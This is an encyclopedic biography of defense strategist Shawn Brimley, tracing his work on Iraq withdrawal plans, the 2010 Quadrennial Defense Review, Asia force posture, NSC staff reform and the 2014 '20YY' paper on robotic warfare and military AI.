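# Shawn Brimley: defense strategist at CNAS, the Pentagon and the National Security Council

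## Who was Shawn Brimley, and how did he enter American defense policy?

Shawn Brimley (1977–2018) was a Canadian-born American defense strategist who worked at the Pentagon, the White House and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a policy research institute in Washington. His obituary in Newsday focuses mainly on his efforts to get the American military to prepare for robotic warfare. He made that case with Robert Work, later deputy secretary of defense, in a January 2014 paper called "20YY". He spent much of his career on less visible work, such as planning documents, other people's drafts and co-written policy papers. He died of colon cancer at 40, about fifteen years after entering the field.

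Three sources agree on the outline of Brimley's career from 2007 onward: CNAS's notice of his death (CNAS, 2018), the witness biography held by the Senate Armed Services Committee, and the family's obituary at Dignity Memorial.

| Years | Post |
|---|---|
| 2004–2006 | Research associate, Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) |
| 2007–2009 | Founding member and first Bacevich Fellow, CNAS |
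| 2009–2011 | Special adviser to the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy |
| 2011–2012 | Director for strategic planning, National Security Council (NSC) staff |
| 2012–2018 | Director of studies and eventually executive vice president, CNAS |

Michèle Flournoy and Kurt Campbell, both veterans of Washington policy work, founded CNAS in 2007. Many of the Obama administration's senior officials at the Pentagon and the State Department came from CNAS. In 2009 Flournoy became Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the Pentagon's senior civilian official for strategy and policy. She had by then worked with Brimley for several years. The NSC staff are the White House officials who coordinate foreign and defense policy for the president.

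### From Mississauga to Washington

Brimley came from Mississauga, a suburb of Toronto. His father, an engineer in the Canadian space program and twice a finalist for the country's astronaut corps, told Newsday that Brimley had said as a teenager that he wanted to be "a strategic analyst". Several tributes mention five years in the Canadian army. According to Dignity Memorial, he was a second lieutenant in the Canadian Army Militia, the part-time reserve, from 1996 to 2001, and received a history degree from Queen's University in 2001. He then taught English in Japan, where he met his future wife, Marjorie Clark.

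Brimley's background was unusual for Washington. Richard Fontaine, the president of CNAS, writes that the usual route is through an elite university, internships and connections, and that Brimley had none of these. His account appears in CNAS's *In Celebration of the Mind & Ideas of Shawn Brimley*, a volume of affectionate tributes by colleagues that is the fullest source on Brimley's life.

Brimley entered the field through CSIS, an older and larger Washington institute, where he supported Flournoy's work. Aidan Winn, who shared a small office with him there, dates their time together to 2004–2006, though Brimley's family says he left in 2007. He also completed a master's degree in security policy at George Washington University in 2007.

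Winn's essay in the CNAS volume gives a good idea of how Brimley worked. He read a great deal of history and was fussy about how people used it. In October 2006 the columnist Thomas Friedman compared the violence in Iraq to the Tet offensive, the communist assault of 1968 that turned American opinion against the Vietnam War. Brimley thought the comparison had some merit but missed the main point. He argued that Tet's planners had wanted to break the South Vietnamese army and bring down the government in Saigon, and that the psychological shock was a by-product. He drew his lesson from what followed, when a new American commander, Creighton Abrams, put more effort into training South Vietnamese forces. That shift came too late for Vietnam, but he thought Iraq might still benefit from a similar turn toward advising. He returned to the idea the next year in his proposals for leaving Iraq.

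### A new Project Solarium

His most ambitious early paper, *Strategic Planning for National Security* (Flournoy and Brimley, 2006), argued that nobody in the executive branch was doing long-range planning across departments. The Defense Department had some capacity for long-range planning, but only for its own purposes. The State Department's planners mostly worked on issues already on the agenda. The White House budget office watched fiscal totals and had little means of checking whether spending followed the president's priorities. The NSC staff might have coordinated these efforts, but they spent their days on crises. Flournoy and Brimley traced much of the problem to 1961, when the Kennedy administration made one adviser responsible for both long-term planning and the president's daily foreign policy work.

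They looked to 1953 for a remedy. Dwight Eisenhower had taken office worried that the country could not sustain the Cold War strategy he had inherited. On May 8 he debated the matter with his advisers in the White House solarium. That discussion led to Project Solarium, an exercise in which three teams each argued for one alternative, as a lawyer argues a case, with estimates of cost and risk. The teams worked at the National War College through June. On July 16 they presented their cases to an enlarged meeting of the National Security Council and questioned one another. Some of those present thought the three sets of conclusions could not be reconciled. Eisenhower disagreed and told the teams to combine the best features into a single policy. Some months later, parts of this work were included in the strategy document NSC 162/2. The Heywood Fellowship's *Project Solarium* (2025), from Oxford,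 still treats the exercise as a model for making hard choices explicit.

What Flournoy and Brimley wanted to recover was the staged disagreement. They proposed:

- a national security review at the start of each presidential term, before departments such as Defense did their own;
- twice-yearly meetings at which the intelligence chief would brief senior officials on possible developments one, five and ten or more years out;
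- an annual crisis exercise for senior officials;
- classified planning guidance over the president's signature;
- joint reviews by the NSC and the budget office of spending on a few top priorities;
- a small NSC office for strategic planning, shielded from daily business.

Brimley would hold a strategic planning post on the NSC staff himself five years later.

The article attributes Solarium's success to Eisenhower's desire for it to work, but only partly addresses the difficulty that a new office does not supply a president's interest. It does concede that no arrangement could guarantee good policy. The American Interest's *Action Memorandum* (2009) also took Eisenhower's planning as the gold standard, but found the situation less dire than critics claimed and credited the George W. Bush administration with a solid foundation to build on. Brimley nevertheless kept to the idea. *Making America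 Grand Again* (Brimley, Flournoy and Singh, 2008), a paper on grand strategy, came out of a process explicitly modeled on Solarium.

### The first hire at CNAS

Brimley was the first person Campbell and Flournoy hired when they set up their institute. James Miller, who joined soon afterward as director of studies and later became under secretary, recalls in the CNAS volume that he wondered whether anyone so young could be that good. The team had seven people in February 2007. Nearly all the founding group were Democrats, but Brimley, still a Canadian citizen, argued hard that the institute had to become bipartisan. He was also the first to hold its fellowship in memory of First Lieutenant Andrew Bacevich Jr.

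The new institute needed a position on Iraq. In January 2007 Bush had announced the "surge", which sent some 30,000 more troops to protect the Iraqi population. He had not followed the advice of the bipartisan Iraq Study Group, which had favored a temporary boost to training and then a much smaller American force. Miller and Brimley got the job of writing the main report. Neither was an expert on the Middle East, as Miller admits, so over many staff meetings they drew on colleagues, board members and officers who had served there.

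In *Enduring U.S. Interests in Iraq*, a one-page brief dated March 20, Flournoy and Brimley (2007) started from American interests and left troop numbers for later. They reduced those interests to "Three No's": no regional war, no al Qaeda safe havens and no genocide. The first two had caused little argument inside CNAS. The third depended on whether the United States, having invaded, owed the Iraqi people anything, and Miller remembers Brimley as perhaps the fiercest of those who said it did.

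The formula dropped the aim of building a democracy. In a longer essay, *No Genocide, No Al Qaeda, No Division of Iraq*, Brimley and Flournoy called exporting democracy by force "a fool's errand". But the formula also gave reasons to stay in Iraq. According to the March brief, guarding the three interests would take tens of thousands of troops for the foreseeable future, even after American forces stopped policing Baghdad.

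### Two plans for leaving Iraq

Washington was then debating whether to set a date for withdrawal from Iraq or to leave only when conditions allowed. *Phased Transition*, the CNAS report that Miller and Brimley published in June 2007, tried to combine the two in what they called a conditions-based timeline. The United States would consult the Iraqi government and then announce dates for political and security goals and for its own final departure. Those dates would stand unless the strategic situation changed enough to justify moving them earlier or later. Miller and Brimley hoped that a public date would make Iraqi politicians act faster (the "Baghdad clock") and American voters more patient (the "Washington clock").

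The force would shrink from about 160,000 troops to about 60,000 and shift from protecting the population to advising Iraqi units and hunting terrorists. The report's summary sets the end of 2008 as the deadline for this transition, though Colin Kahl, a Georgetown professor and CNAS fellow, later described it as taking two years. The last troops would ideally leave by the end of 2012. The report also included a Plan B in case things went badly and a Plan C for withdrawing under fire. *Strategic Reset* (2007), a rival plan published the same month, would have redeployed the troops within a year.

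By 2008 violence had fallen, and Brimley's attention shifted to bargaining. In *The Case for Conditional Engagement in Iraq*, Kahl and Brimley (2008) set out three choices. Bush's unconditional support for the Iraqi government was "all carrots, and no sticks", and unconditional withdrawal was the reverse. Under conditional engagement, the option they preferred, Washington would begin to withdraw but offer to keep a residual force to support the government only as long as Iraqi leaders made political compromises. This would work only if Iraqi leaders believed both the threat to leave and the promise to stay.

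Brimley, Flournoy and Kahl developed the idea at length in CNAS's *Shaping the Iraq Inheritance* (2008). They wanted Prime Minister Nouri al-Maliki's Shia-led government to take the Sons of Iraq, Sunni fighters who had turned against al Qaeda, into the army, police and ministries. They also asked for a law on sharing oil revenue and a way to settle Arab–Kurdish disputes over places such as Kirkuk. A "condition" now meant something Iraqi politicians had to do to keep American help, whereas in the 2007 plan it had meant a change in the situation that might move a date.

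The retired general Jack Keane, an early advocate of the surge, objected to the plan at the launch, saying the war was nearly won, as recorded in CNAS's *Pivot Point* (2008). Critics on the left thought the plan was a way of staying in Iraq. Charles Knight of the Project on Defense Alternatives wrote in Common Dreams (2008) that it contained "structures of dependency that have no end point". He cited its proposal that Americans restrict the movements of the Sons of Iraq and monitor them closely, which he thought was not a job for an army about to leave.

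The Center for American Progress Action Fund argued that the report never defined its conditions beyond words like "accommodation" and overestimated how much Iraqi leaders wanted American troops. It also said the strategy could be tried only once and would fail if Baghdad called the bluff. Finally, it asked why leaving would become acceptable once Iraqi politicians had failed to pass some laws, if it risked genocide and regional war. That last objection seems to me the hardest to answer, because the Three No's made the threat to leave less believable.

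### What became of the proposals

Brimley became an American citizen before joining the new administration in 2009, and several of his co-authors joined it too. On February 27, in *Responsibly Ending the War in Iraq*, Obama (2009) announced a withdrawal timetable that looks much like theirs.

| | *Phased Transition* | *Shaping the Iraq Inheritance* | Obama's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troops left after the main drawdown | about 60,000 | about 60,000 | 35,000–50,000 |
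| Date for reaching that level | end of 2008 | mid-2010 | August 31, 2010 |
| Final departure | ideally end of 2012 | dependent on Iraqi political progress | end of 2011 |

Obama spoke of removing the combat brigades over 18 months, while Kahl counts 19, which fits a start at the inauguration. In the CNAS volume, Kahl calls the outcome "remarkably similar" to what he and Brimley had recommended, and he can point to ways their advice might have reached the administration. They sent the Obama campaign a confidential memo in September 2008. General Ray Odierno, who drew up the option Obama chose, had read the 2008 report closely. Flournoy, Miller, Kahl and Brimley were all at the Pentagon during the review.

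Kahl was a co-author and a participant, so he knows the story well and has a stake in it. The resemblance is also weaker evidence than it looks. Obama had campaigned on a 16-month withdrawal with a residual force of unstated size, and his end date came from a 2008 agreement with Iraq that, as PolitiFact noted, already required all American troops to leave by the end of 2011. The CNAS plan's distinctive feature was its bargain with Iraqi leaders, and little of that survived in Obama's policy. He promised training for Iraqi forces "as long as they remain non-sectarian", but he did not tie the timetable to a list of political concessions. Kahl himself says that the Bush administration's agreement contained no such conditions and that Obama's team could be faulted for the same omission.

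His claim that the work was prescient is better supported. Brimley and Kahl warned in the *Los Angeles Times* in August 2008 that Maliki's treatment of the Sons of Iraq risked another round of Sunni violence. Maliki broke his promises to bring the Sons of Iraq into the security forces, and his government cracked down on Sunni protests in 2013. Al Qaeda in Iraq, which Knight had expected to fade once the Americans left, returned as the Islamic State.

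The CNAS paper also predicted that American leverage would shrink as the Iraqi government grew more confident. In 2011 Obama was willing to leave 5,000 trainers in Iraq, on terms that included legal protection for them and some reforms, but the talks failed. Kahl reads the failure as confirmation of the prediction. The Center for American Progress Action Fund, which thought the leverage was overrated from the start, would have expected the same result. Nobody tried the full bargain in 2008, so it is impossible to tell from the record which of them was right. The best evidence for Kahl's side comes from 2014, when the Islamic State had overrun much of Iraq's north and west and Washington could make Maliki's departure a condition of military help.

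Miller is harder on the 2007 report than Kahl is on its successor, though he still thinks the 2007 plan was close to the best available at the time. He writes in the CNAS volume that he and Brimley overestimated how many advisers the Pentagon and other departments could and would produce, and how much the Iraqi security services wanted to reform. More fundamentally, they counted on Washington to keep pressing Baghdad for a fair deal for the Sunnis, but Washington turned its attention elsewhere.

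## What did he do at the Pentagon and the White House?

Brimley followed Flournoy to the Pentagon in early 2009 as her special adviser and spent most of his first year on the 2010 Quadrennial Defense Review (QDR). Congress had made the review a standing requirement in 1999, according to *Quadrennial Defense Review*, a report by GAO, the congressional audit office. Every four years, civilian officials, the armed services and the regional commands argued over which threats mattered most and what forces to build against them, and the Pentagon published a report. Anthony Cordesman, a veteran analyst at CSIS, called the QDR "the most pointless and destructive planning effort imaginable", because it had no firm connection to budgets or to decisions about weapons and personnel. Kathleen Hicks and Sam Brannen, who worked on the review with Brimley, write in the CNAS volume of tributes that he loved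 that quotation.

### Today's wars or the next one

The main dispute in 2009 was over how much money and attention the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan should take from preparing for future wars. Robert Gates, Bush's defense secretary, whom Obama had kept on, had complained in 2008 of "Next-War-itis" among the Pentagon's leaders. He accepted that the military had to prepare for every kind of conflict, including war with another major state, but thought this meant diverting some time and resources from the high-end missions the services preferred. Some in the department wanted to move on from the post-9/11 operations because these were delaying investment in future forces while China's military grew more capable.

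Brimley helped write the theme meant to reconcile the two camps, "rebalancing the force" between present and future needs. It appeared in the QDR two years before "rebalance" became the administration's word for its Asia policy. When the report came out on February 1, 2010, Flournoy explained it in much the same terms, saying it aimed to fight the current wars better and make reforms at the department permanent (Garamone, 2010, *Review aims to rebalance forces, puts people first*).

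Accounts differ on how large a part Brimley had in the review. Miller, who was Flournoy's principal deputy, writes that Flournoy asked Brimley to lead it. Hicks, who ran the office that produced the QDR, and Brannen call him a key member of the writing team, on loan from Flournoy's staff. They say he drafted the sections on the global environment, on force posture and defense relations with other countries, and on reform. They also credit three other officials, David Ochmanek, Amanda Dory and Eric Ridge, with major roles.

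Hicks and Brannen's version is more convincing because Hicks supervised the work and the two of them can say which parts Brimley wrote. Less detailed accounts are consistent with theirs. In *Shawn Brimley's Town*, Exum (2018) says Brimley wrote "a good portion" of the document, and Flournoy remembers him as a core member of the strategy office. His Senate Armed Services Committee biography lists strategy, force planning and overseas basing among his duties but does not say he led the review. Miller may have meant that Brimley led the drafting.

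### The global commons

The part of the QDR most closely tied to Brimley is its emphasis on the "global commons", domains that no state owns and many use, especially international waters, space and cyberspace. In 1890 the naval theorist Alfred Thayer Mahan compared the sea to "a wide common". In 2003 the political scientist Barry Posen argued that American power rested on "command of the commons", his term for the United States' ability to make far more military use of the sea, air and space than anyone else and to deny them to others.

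Brimley had written about the commons at CNAS. Flournoy and Brimley (2009) took up Posen's argument in *The Contested Commons*, a July article for the U.S. Naval Institute's magazine, and asked what a changing world meant for that power. World Politics Review's *Under the Influence* treated the article as a preview of the QDR and picked out three threats from it: rising powers seeking influence over the commons, enemies who mix conventional and irregular methods, and failing states.

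The commons matter to military planners because American forces have to cross oceans to fight, and rely on satellites and computer networks when they arrive. Even without an equal fleet, an opponent can exploit this by using long-range missiles to threaten aircraft carriers and air bases, and other weapons to disable satellites or disrupt networks. Planners call this anti-access and area denial (A2/AD). Anti-access means keeping an enemy out of a region, and area denial means stopping it from operating freely once there. Hicks and Brannen say concern for the commons shaped the QDR's requirements for future weapons and forces to meet such threats.

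They also say that Brimley could rightly claim the QDR's emphasis on the commons as his own. That seems fair, although the concept was already in official use. *Defense Alternatives* (Blaker 2010) describes it as a key idea in the maritime strategy that the Navy, Marine Corps and Coast Guard issued in October 2007. CNAS was also still working on the subject, and its January 2010 report, *Contested Commons* (Denmark and Mulvenon), thanks Brimley for his support. He and Flournoy took an idea already popular among naval strategists and academics and made it part of a strategy for the whole department.

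### What the critics said

The QDR's six priority missions included deterring and defeating aggression in anti-access environments and operating effectively in cyberspace. Most reviewers thought the QDR had identified the right problems but doubted that it had done enough about them. In *The 2010 Quadrennial Defense Review* (2010), the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a defense research institute, called the list of challenges reasonable. But CSBA also found that the QDR lacked operational concepts, or accounts of how forces would achieve its aims, which made it hard to decide what to buy first. CSBA thought the review focused so heavily on Iraq, Afghanistan and terrorism that it seemed to discount the urgency of spending on anti-access threats, space and cyberspace.

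*The 2010 Quadrennial Defense Review*, an assessment by Brimley's old institute, CSIS, praised the Pentagon review's method for deciding how large a force the country needed. It gave an "incomplete" to the plans for a joint air-sea concept and new long-range strike weapons, and to the proposals on overseas posture. Representative Howard McKeon, the senior Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, told Gates that the Pentagon's review described the anti-access threat from China very well but understated what it would take to defeat it. Inside Pentagon reported the exchange in *Pentagon Leaders Defend Quadrennial Defense Review Against Criticism* (2010).

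Congress had also required an independent panel to examine the QDR. Stephen Hadley, George W. Bush's national security adviser, and William Perry, Bill Clinton's defense secretary, led it. Their July 2010 report concluded that the QDR had understandably focused on the wars in progress, but was not the long-term planning document the law had called for. The panel wanted a larger Navy and more forces for the Asia-Pacific, and warned that aging equipment and rising personnel costs were leading to a "train wreck". It also complained that QDRs in general had become justifications of existing plans, with small changes. Brimley had argued in 2006 that the government neglected long-range planning, and the panel found the same fault in a review he had helped to write.

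### A missing log and a leaked draft

Hicks and Brannen also record two procedural mistakes. Every service, command and interested office in the Pentagon sends the QDR team comments on the draft. The team normally enters each comment in a spreadsheet with the official response, so that senior leaders can approve the decisions and prepare for objections. Brimley shared responsibility for this log with the QDR's executive secretariat. Late in the process, his superiors learned by chance that he had given up on it. Some offices complained, with reason, that the drafters had ignored their comments without explanation, and more senior officials had to scramble to resolve the disputes.

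The other mistake was that Brimley had been working on the unclassified draft at home and emailing it to people he trusted, inside and outside the Pentagon, without telling his superiors. This was common practice at research institutes, but the Pentagon worried about leaks and about losing track of versions. The draft he had been working with reached the press in January 2010, more than a week before publication and without some important edits. Hicks and Brannen connect the leak with his habit of sharing but do not say who gave the text to reporters.

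The leak mattered because it let people see what the Pentagon had changed. Inside Defense's *Gates* (2010), a trade-press story from January 30, reported that the final version played down an earlier draft's language on China as a potential enemy. The comparison was awkward because McKeon and others would soon accuse the Pentagon of neglecting threats from states. Brimley shrugged the episodes off when colleagues later teased him about them. But one colleague recalls that when he prepared a memo for the defense secretary in 2011, he took care over every step, including the tracking barcode.

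### Where to put American forces in Asia

Brimley next worked on a review of force posture, meaning where the United States keeps its forces abroad and on what terms. Under Donald Rumsfeld, Gates's predecessor, the Pentagon had begun bringing troops home on the theory that they could deploy quickly in a crisis. Congress liked the policy because it put military spending in members' own districts. Brimley thought it overlooked the value of forces stationed in a region as the clearest sign that the United States intended to defend its interests there.

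Lindsey Ford, Jim Mitre and Susanna Blume, who knew him from the Pentagon, describe his white paper on Asia in the CNAS volume. It set three tests for American posture in the region, which colleagues jokingly called "the Brimley Doctrine":

- **Geographically distributed.** American forces in Asia were concentrated in large garrisons in Japan and South Korea. Brimley wanted them to work more with countries in Southeast Asia and around the Indian Ocean, whose economies were growing fast and which shared American concerns about piracy, terrorism and natural disasters.
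- **Operationally resilient.** China's missiles could threaten a small number of large, well-known bases. Forces would therefore have to spread out, harden and disguise their facilities, and be ready to defend them. Deterrence would be more credible if China could not expect to knock out American forces at the start of a war.
- **Politically sustainable.** Cities in Japan and South Korea had grown up around some American bases, and the people living nearby had legitimate complaints. Moving those bases to less crowded areas might preserve local consent to the American presence.

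These aims can conflict. Spreading forces more widely means asking more governments and communities to accept them, and a remote site that causes less political trouble may be a worse place to fight from. Ford and her co-authors present the three aims together and say little about how Brimley would have chosen between them.

Gates used the three phrases in June 2010 at the Shangri-La Dialogue, an annual meeting of defense ministers in Singapore. The United States then began new rotations, in which its units visit for months at a time without a permanent base. Obama announced in November 2011 that Marines would rotate through Darwin, in northern Australia. The Navy sent the first of a series of coastal combat ships to Singapore in 2013, and a 2014 agreement gave American forces wider access to bases in the Philippines. The Pentagon also spent money on making its Pacific bases harder to destroy.

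The base relocations within Japan and South Korea are weaker evidence of his influence. The United States and Japan had agreed in 1996 to relocate the Futenma air station on Okinawa, and plans to move American troops out of central Seoul also predated the Obama administration. Brimley's paper gave a shared rationale for these older plans and the new rotations.

### Was he an architect of the rebalance?

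Ford, Mitre and Blume call Brimley "a principal architect" of the rebalance to the Asia-Pacific, the Obama administration's effort to shift attention and resources toward the region. Other colleagues describe a smaller role. Hicks and Brannen write that he "helped his colleagues in the Plans Office" to develop the posture initiatives, which suggests that others were in charge of them. Jerry Hendrix, a Navy officer who later joined CNAS, remembers working with him on Pacific posture in late 2009, but says the project involved little writing. *Vale Shawn Brimley* (2018), a tribute from Australia's United States Studies Centre, calls him a major architect of the Darwin announcement. He was on the NSC staff by the time of that announcement.

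The rebalance also went far beyond military posture, with a planned Pacific trade agreement and a diplomatic campaign in Southeast Asia. The main public advocates were Secretary of State Hillary Clinton, who set out the policy in an October 2011 essay; her assistant secretary Kurt Campbell, Brimley's former boss at CNAS; and the national security adviser, Tom Donilon. Brimley has a good claim to credit for the three tests, and so for an important part of the military side, but there isn't enough evidence to call him a principal architect of the whole policy.

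### On the NSC staff

Brimley also helped with the government's strategy for national security in space before moving to the White House in 2011 as director for strategic planning. A director on the NSC staff is a working-level official, below the senior directors and well below the national security adviser. His superior was Derek Chollet, another CNAS alumnus.

The public record shows very little of what Brimley himself did at the NSC. The best account is by Dafna Rand, a fellow NSC director, who writes in the CNAS volume that he was involved in the decision to use force in Libya. She says he coordinated experts and officials across the government and built links between the NSC's regional offices and those covering subjects such as terrorism. He also enjoyed working on defense strategy with the White House budget staff, who sat one floor below.

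Rand does not say what Brimley recommended on Libya, or whether he changed anyone's mind. He may not have taken part in the original decision. American strikes began on March 19, 2011, and Brimley spent some of that year at the Pentagon, so unless he moved to the White House very early in the year, he would have joined the deliberations after the bombing had started.

Some of what Brimley learned from the job appears in *Enabling Decision* (Brimley, Rand and colleagues, 2015), a June 2015 report advising the next president on how to run the NSC staff. It drew on interviews with serving officials and on three of the four authors' own time at the White House. The staff had grown from fewer than 20 experts under Kennedy to just under 400. Most were directors, who spent much of their time preparing for trips and meetings, checking talking points and answering email. Hundreds of cables, intelligence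 reports and news items could arrive in a single day. According to the report, some of the best staff tried to ignore these and read finished analysis instead, though senior officials expected them to be up to date.

The report's main criticism was that decisions kept going to officials too senior to be making them. Directors chaired the lowest level of interagency meetings. Committees of assistant secretaries, deputy secretaries and cabinet members sat above them, with the president's own council at the top. The lower committees often just exchanged information and passed the choice upward, although only the hardest questions were supposed to reach the top. As a result, cabinet secretaries found themselves debating tactics. Some cabinet officials complained that they could start their own jobs only after a full day of White House meetings.

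Directors also had trouble making departments carry out what the president had decided. More than two-thirds of the staff were on loan from other agencies, usually for a year or two. A director might have to press a senior official whose department would later decide on his or her promotion. Brimley and colleagues therefore recommended:

- loans of at least 18 months, and preferably two years, with some assurance that home agencies would reward the service;
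- training in the tools for carrying out policy, such as presidential directives and executive orders;
- clear instructions about which decisions the lower committees should make themselves;
- memos that set out several options with their pros and cons and recorded important disagreements;
- close work with the budget office over several years, since a presidential speech does not move money by itself.

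The report used the rebalance to Asia as an example of a presidential initiative that the budget would have to put into effect. It also shows how Brimley's views had changed since 2006, when he had put much of his hope in new procedures and a planning office. The later report called the demand for a more "strategic" NSC staff a cliché and said that being strategic was as much a "mindset" as a set of documents. Whether staff had time to plan depended largely on the people at the top and what they asked for.

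That partly answers the objection that an office cannot make a president interested in planning, though the solution still depends on the president. Others still wanted the office. In its own recommendations for the next administration, FPRI (2016), a research institute in Philadelphia, called on the president to "appoint and empower" a strategic planning directorate on the NSC staff.

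## What did he and Robert Work argue about robots and artificial intelligence in war?

After Brimley returned to CNAS in late 2012, much of what he wrote over the next two years was about technology. His most important partner in this work was Robert Work, a retired Marine colonel and former Under Secretary of the Navy who became CNAS's chief executive. Brimley wrote his first big paper on the subject with two other colleagues.

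In *Game Changers*, Brimley, FitzGerald and Sayler (2013) warned that advanced technology was spreading fast enough to threaten the American lead in weapons. The paper grew out of NeXTech, a series of Pentagon war games run by Ben FitzGerald, who had asked Brimley to join them to bring in a strategist's view. The paper covered 3D printing, autonomous drones, lasers and other directed-energy weapons, cyber weapons, and ways of improving soldiers' performance. In a review written with Krajewski for a maritime security site, Scott Cheney Peters called a good part of it a "familiar retread" for the site's regular readers.

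FitzGerald and Kelley Sayler reread the paper four years later for the CNAS volume of tributes. They thought its diagnosis was still right but found its recommendations "not as compelling", because the problem was too large for one short paper to solve. They recalled that the three of them never agreed on what to fix first. Brimley thought the Pentagon needed a better strategy, and concepts and force plans to match it. FitzGerald doubted that the department could carry out even the right strategy without changing how it and its contractors worked.

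### Why guided weapons came first

*20YY* (Work and Brimley, 2014), published four months after *Game Changers*, starts with the fact that for most of history most weapons missed their targets, and by more at longer range. In the Second World War, half of the unguided bombs an American aircraft dropped could be expected to land more than 3,300 feet from the target. Armies made up for this by concentrating more guns, aircraft and men in one place.

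Guided munitions correct their own course, so they can be as accurate at their longest range as at their shortest. That made it worth shooting from much farther away, which required a way to find distant targets. Work and Brimley call the resulting system a battle network, made up of sensors, command posts and the weapons they direct. Britain had one in 1940, when radar stations and spotters reported to operations centers that sent up fighters, but the fighters fired unguided bullets. The United States combined battle networks with guided weapons on a large scale. Guided weapons were less than 10 percent of the munitions it used in the 1991 Gulf War and nearly 65 percent in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

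By 2014 other countries were catching up. Brimley had worked at the Pentagon on the A2/AD problem posed by China's missiles. Iran was also passing guided weapons to Hezbollah, and an insurgent could pack explosives into a store-bought drone.

Much of this part of the paper was Work's. According to an endnote, the thinking on guided weapons came from a year of discussions in 2006 between Work and Barry Watts, another defense analyst. Work and Brimley adapted the paper's title from war games that the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment ran from 1995 to 2000. The games were set in "20XX", a date left vague so that nobody would waste time arguing about it, and the paper used a similarly vague date for what Work and Brimley thought would come next.

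### From costly people to cheap swarms

Work and Brimley concluded that rising costs would shrink the American force just as fighting became more lethal. The cost of each active-duty service member had grown by 57 percent between fiscal 2001 and 2012, and they warned that personnel could take 46 percent of the defense budget by fiscal 2021, up from 34 percent in 2012. New crewed ships and aircraft also cost far more than the ones they replaced.

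That did not happen. Military pay and the defense health program, the closest match to their measure, took around 30 percent of the Pentagon's base budget in 2021. Their figure came from the budget analyst Todd Harrison, who assumed that the cost per person would rise by 2.6 percent a year above inflation while budgets stayed flat or fell. Nine years of that growth would add about 26 percent to the cost per person and bring the share to roughly 43 percent if the budget and the number of troops stayed the same. Reaching 46 percent would also require a budget cut of about 7 percent. Congress began raising defense spending again in the second half of the decade, and the active force shrank only slightly, from about 1.4 million to about 1.35 million. Personnel costs therefore created less pressure to adopt robots than the paper suggested.

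Work and Brimley predicted more accurately where the technology would come from. Government research had produced stealth, satellites and guided weapons during the Cold War. The two men expected private companies to lead this time, because the computing, artificial intelligence, batteries and small sensors that robots need all had large civilian markets. They therefore expected unmanned systems to become more capable and cheaper whether or not any army paid for the research.

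Work and Brimley argued that cheap machines would make numbers matter again. The Pentagon already owned nearly 11,000 drones, but mostly used them to support crewed units. The two men imagined large swarms designed so that a commander could accept losing many drones. Unlike a single expensive aircraft, whose loss ends the whole capability, a swarm can carry on after losing a tenth of its drones.

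They illustrate the economics with missile defense. To be sure of stopping one ballistic missile, a defender fires two interceptors at $10 million to $15 million each, spending $20 million to $30 million. Stopping a hundred missiles would take 200 interceptors and cost $2 billion to $3 billion. The attacker wins the exchange whenever its missile costs less than the two interceptors. Work and Brimley do not give a price for the attacker's missile, but if it cost $2 million, the defender would spend 10 to 15 times as much. Against a $50,000 drone, the ratio would be at least 400 to one. A defender may still accept the cost if the missile is heading for an aircraft carrier, which is why they describe the exchange as a losing one "over the long run". They hoped that lasers and electromagnetic guns, which cost little per shot, would make defense more affordable.

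### What they said about artificial intelligence

In the paper, Work and Brimley expected artificial intelligence to stay confined to specific problems in the near future, with people supplying context and judgment. Over time, they expected fewer situations to require a human "in the loop", meaning a person who must approve an action before the machine takes it. In the far future, they thought computers might make their own decisions within rules that people had set beforehand.

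Brimley and Work expected soldiers to work with machines rather than simply be replaced by them, and they thought the side that combined human and machine intelligence best would probably win wars. Their model was a form of chess, described by the economist Tyler Cowen, in which teams of people and computers had beaten both the best players and the best programs. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little, which weakens the analogy. The military claim could still be right, because war has no fixed rules and the enemy works hard to create situations that no program has encountered.

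Because companies were leading the development of robotics, Work and Brimley also thought another country might surprise the United States. Any country with a good robotics industry could move first, and a robot weapon under test would be harder for outsiders to spot than a new crewed aircraft. A Japanese team had just dominated a Pentagon-sponsored contest for rescue robots, and they thought a less friendly country could do something similar. They even thought that military power might depend less on population, so that a small, rich state such as Singapore or Qatar could field forces well beyond its traditional size.

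Brimley and Work leave a tension in their account of swarms unresolved. They expect swarms to win by reacting much faster than people can. Yet in the paper's main example, the swarm jams and deceives the enemy by itself, then passes targets to human controllers "who can authorize lethal engagements". Waiting for that approval gives up some of the speed. In a companion article, *20YY*, Scharre and Brimley (2014) listed the right balance between autonomy and human control among the unanswered questions. Paul Scharre was a former Pentagon official who had come to CNAS to run the research program that followed the paper.

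### Did the Pentagon require a human in the loop?

Work and Brimley write that Pentagon guidelines at the time required a human in the loop for "offensive lethal force decisions", citing Directive 3000.09, the department's November 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons. The directive's basic rule is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human in the loop or specify what level of judgment is appropriate.

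The directive let the services develop and field weapons that attack only targets a person has selected, without special permission. It also allowed supervised systems that defend bases and ships against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, provided the systems did not select humans as targets. Machines could use non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment. Anything else needed approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. One of them was the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the post Flournoy had held until early that year.

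The directive therefore required a demanding review of lethal autonomous weapons for offensive use but did not ban them. An endnote in "20YY" describes this more accurately than the main text, saying that the directive "restricts" such force outside narrow defensive roles. The main text's looser wording is surprising because Scharre had led the working group that drafted the directive, and Work and Brimley thank him for his contributions to the paper.

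### A drone near the Senkaku Islands

In September 2013 a Chinese military drone flew toward the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. Japan sent up F-15 fighters. Japanese officials then discussed shooting down such drones, and China's defense ministry said it would regard that as an act of war.

Work and Brimley use the incident to explain how drones could affect crisis stability, the chance that two sides in a tense standoff avoid a war neither wants. Over decades, the crews of ships, submarines and aircraft had developed habits for dealing with each other at close range, but nobody had such habits for drones. A government might destroy a drone as a mild warning, while its opponent saw an attack on its armed forces. If both sides sent autonomous machines, there might be no one on the scene to judge what the other side meant. They call the prospects for miscalculation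 in such places "quite high" and say that leaders will have to develop new norms.

Brimley put the danger more strongly in *Time to Get Ready for War in the Robotic Age*, which he wrote with Scharre. They said that unmanned systems might lower the threshold for using force and that autonomous weapons "could spark an accidental war", but they did not explain how.

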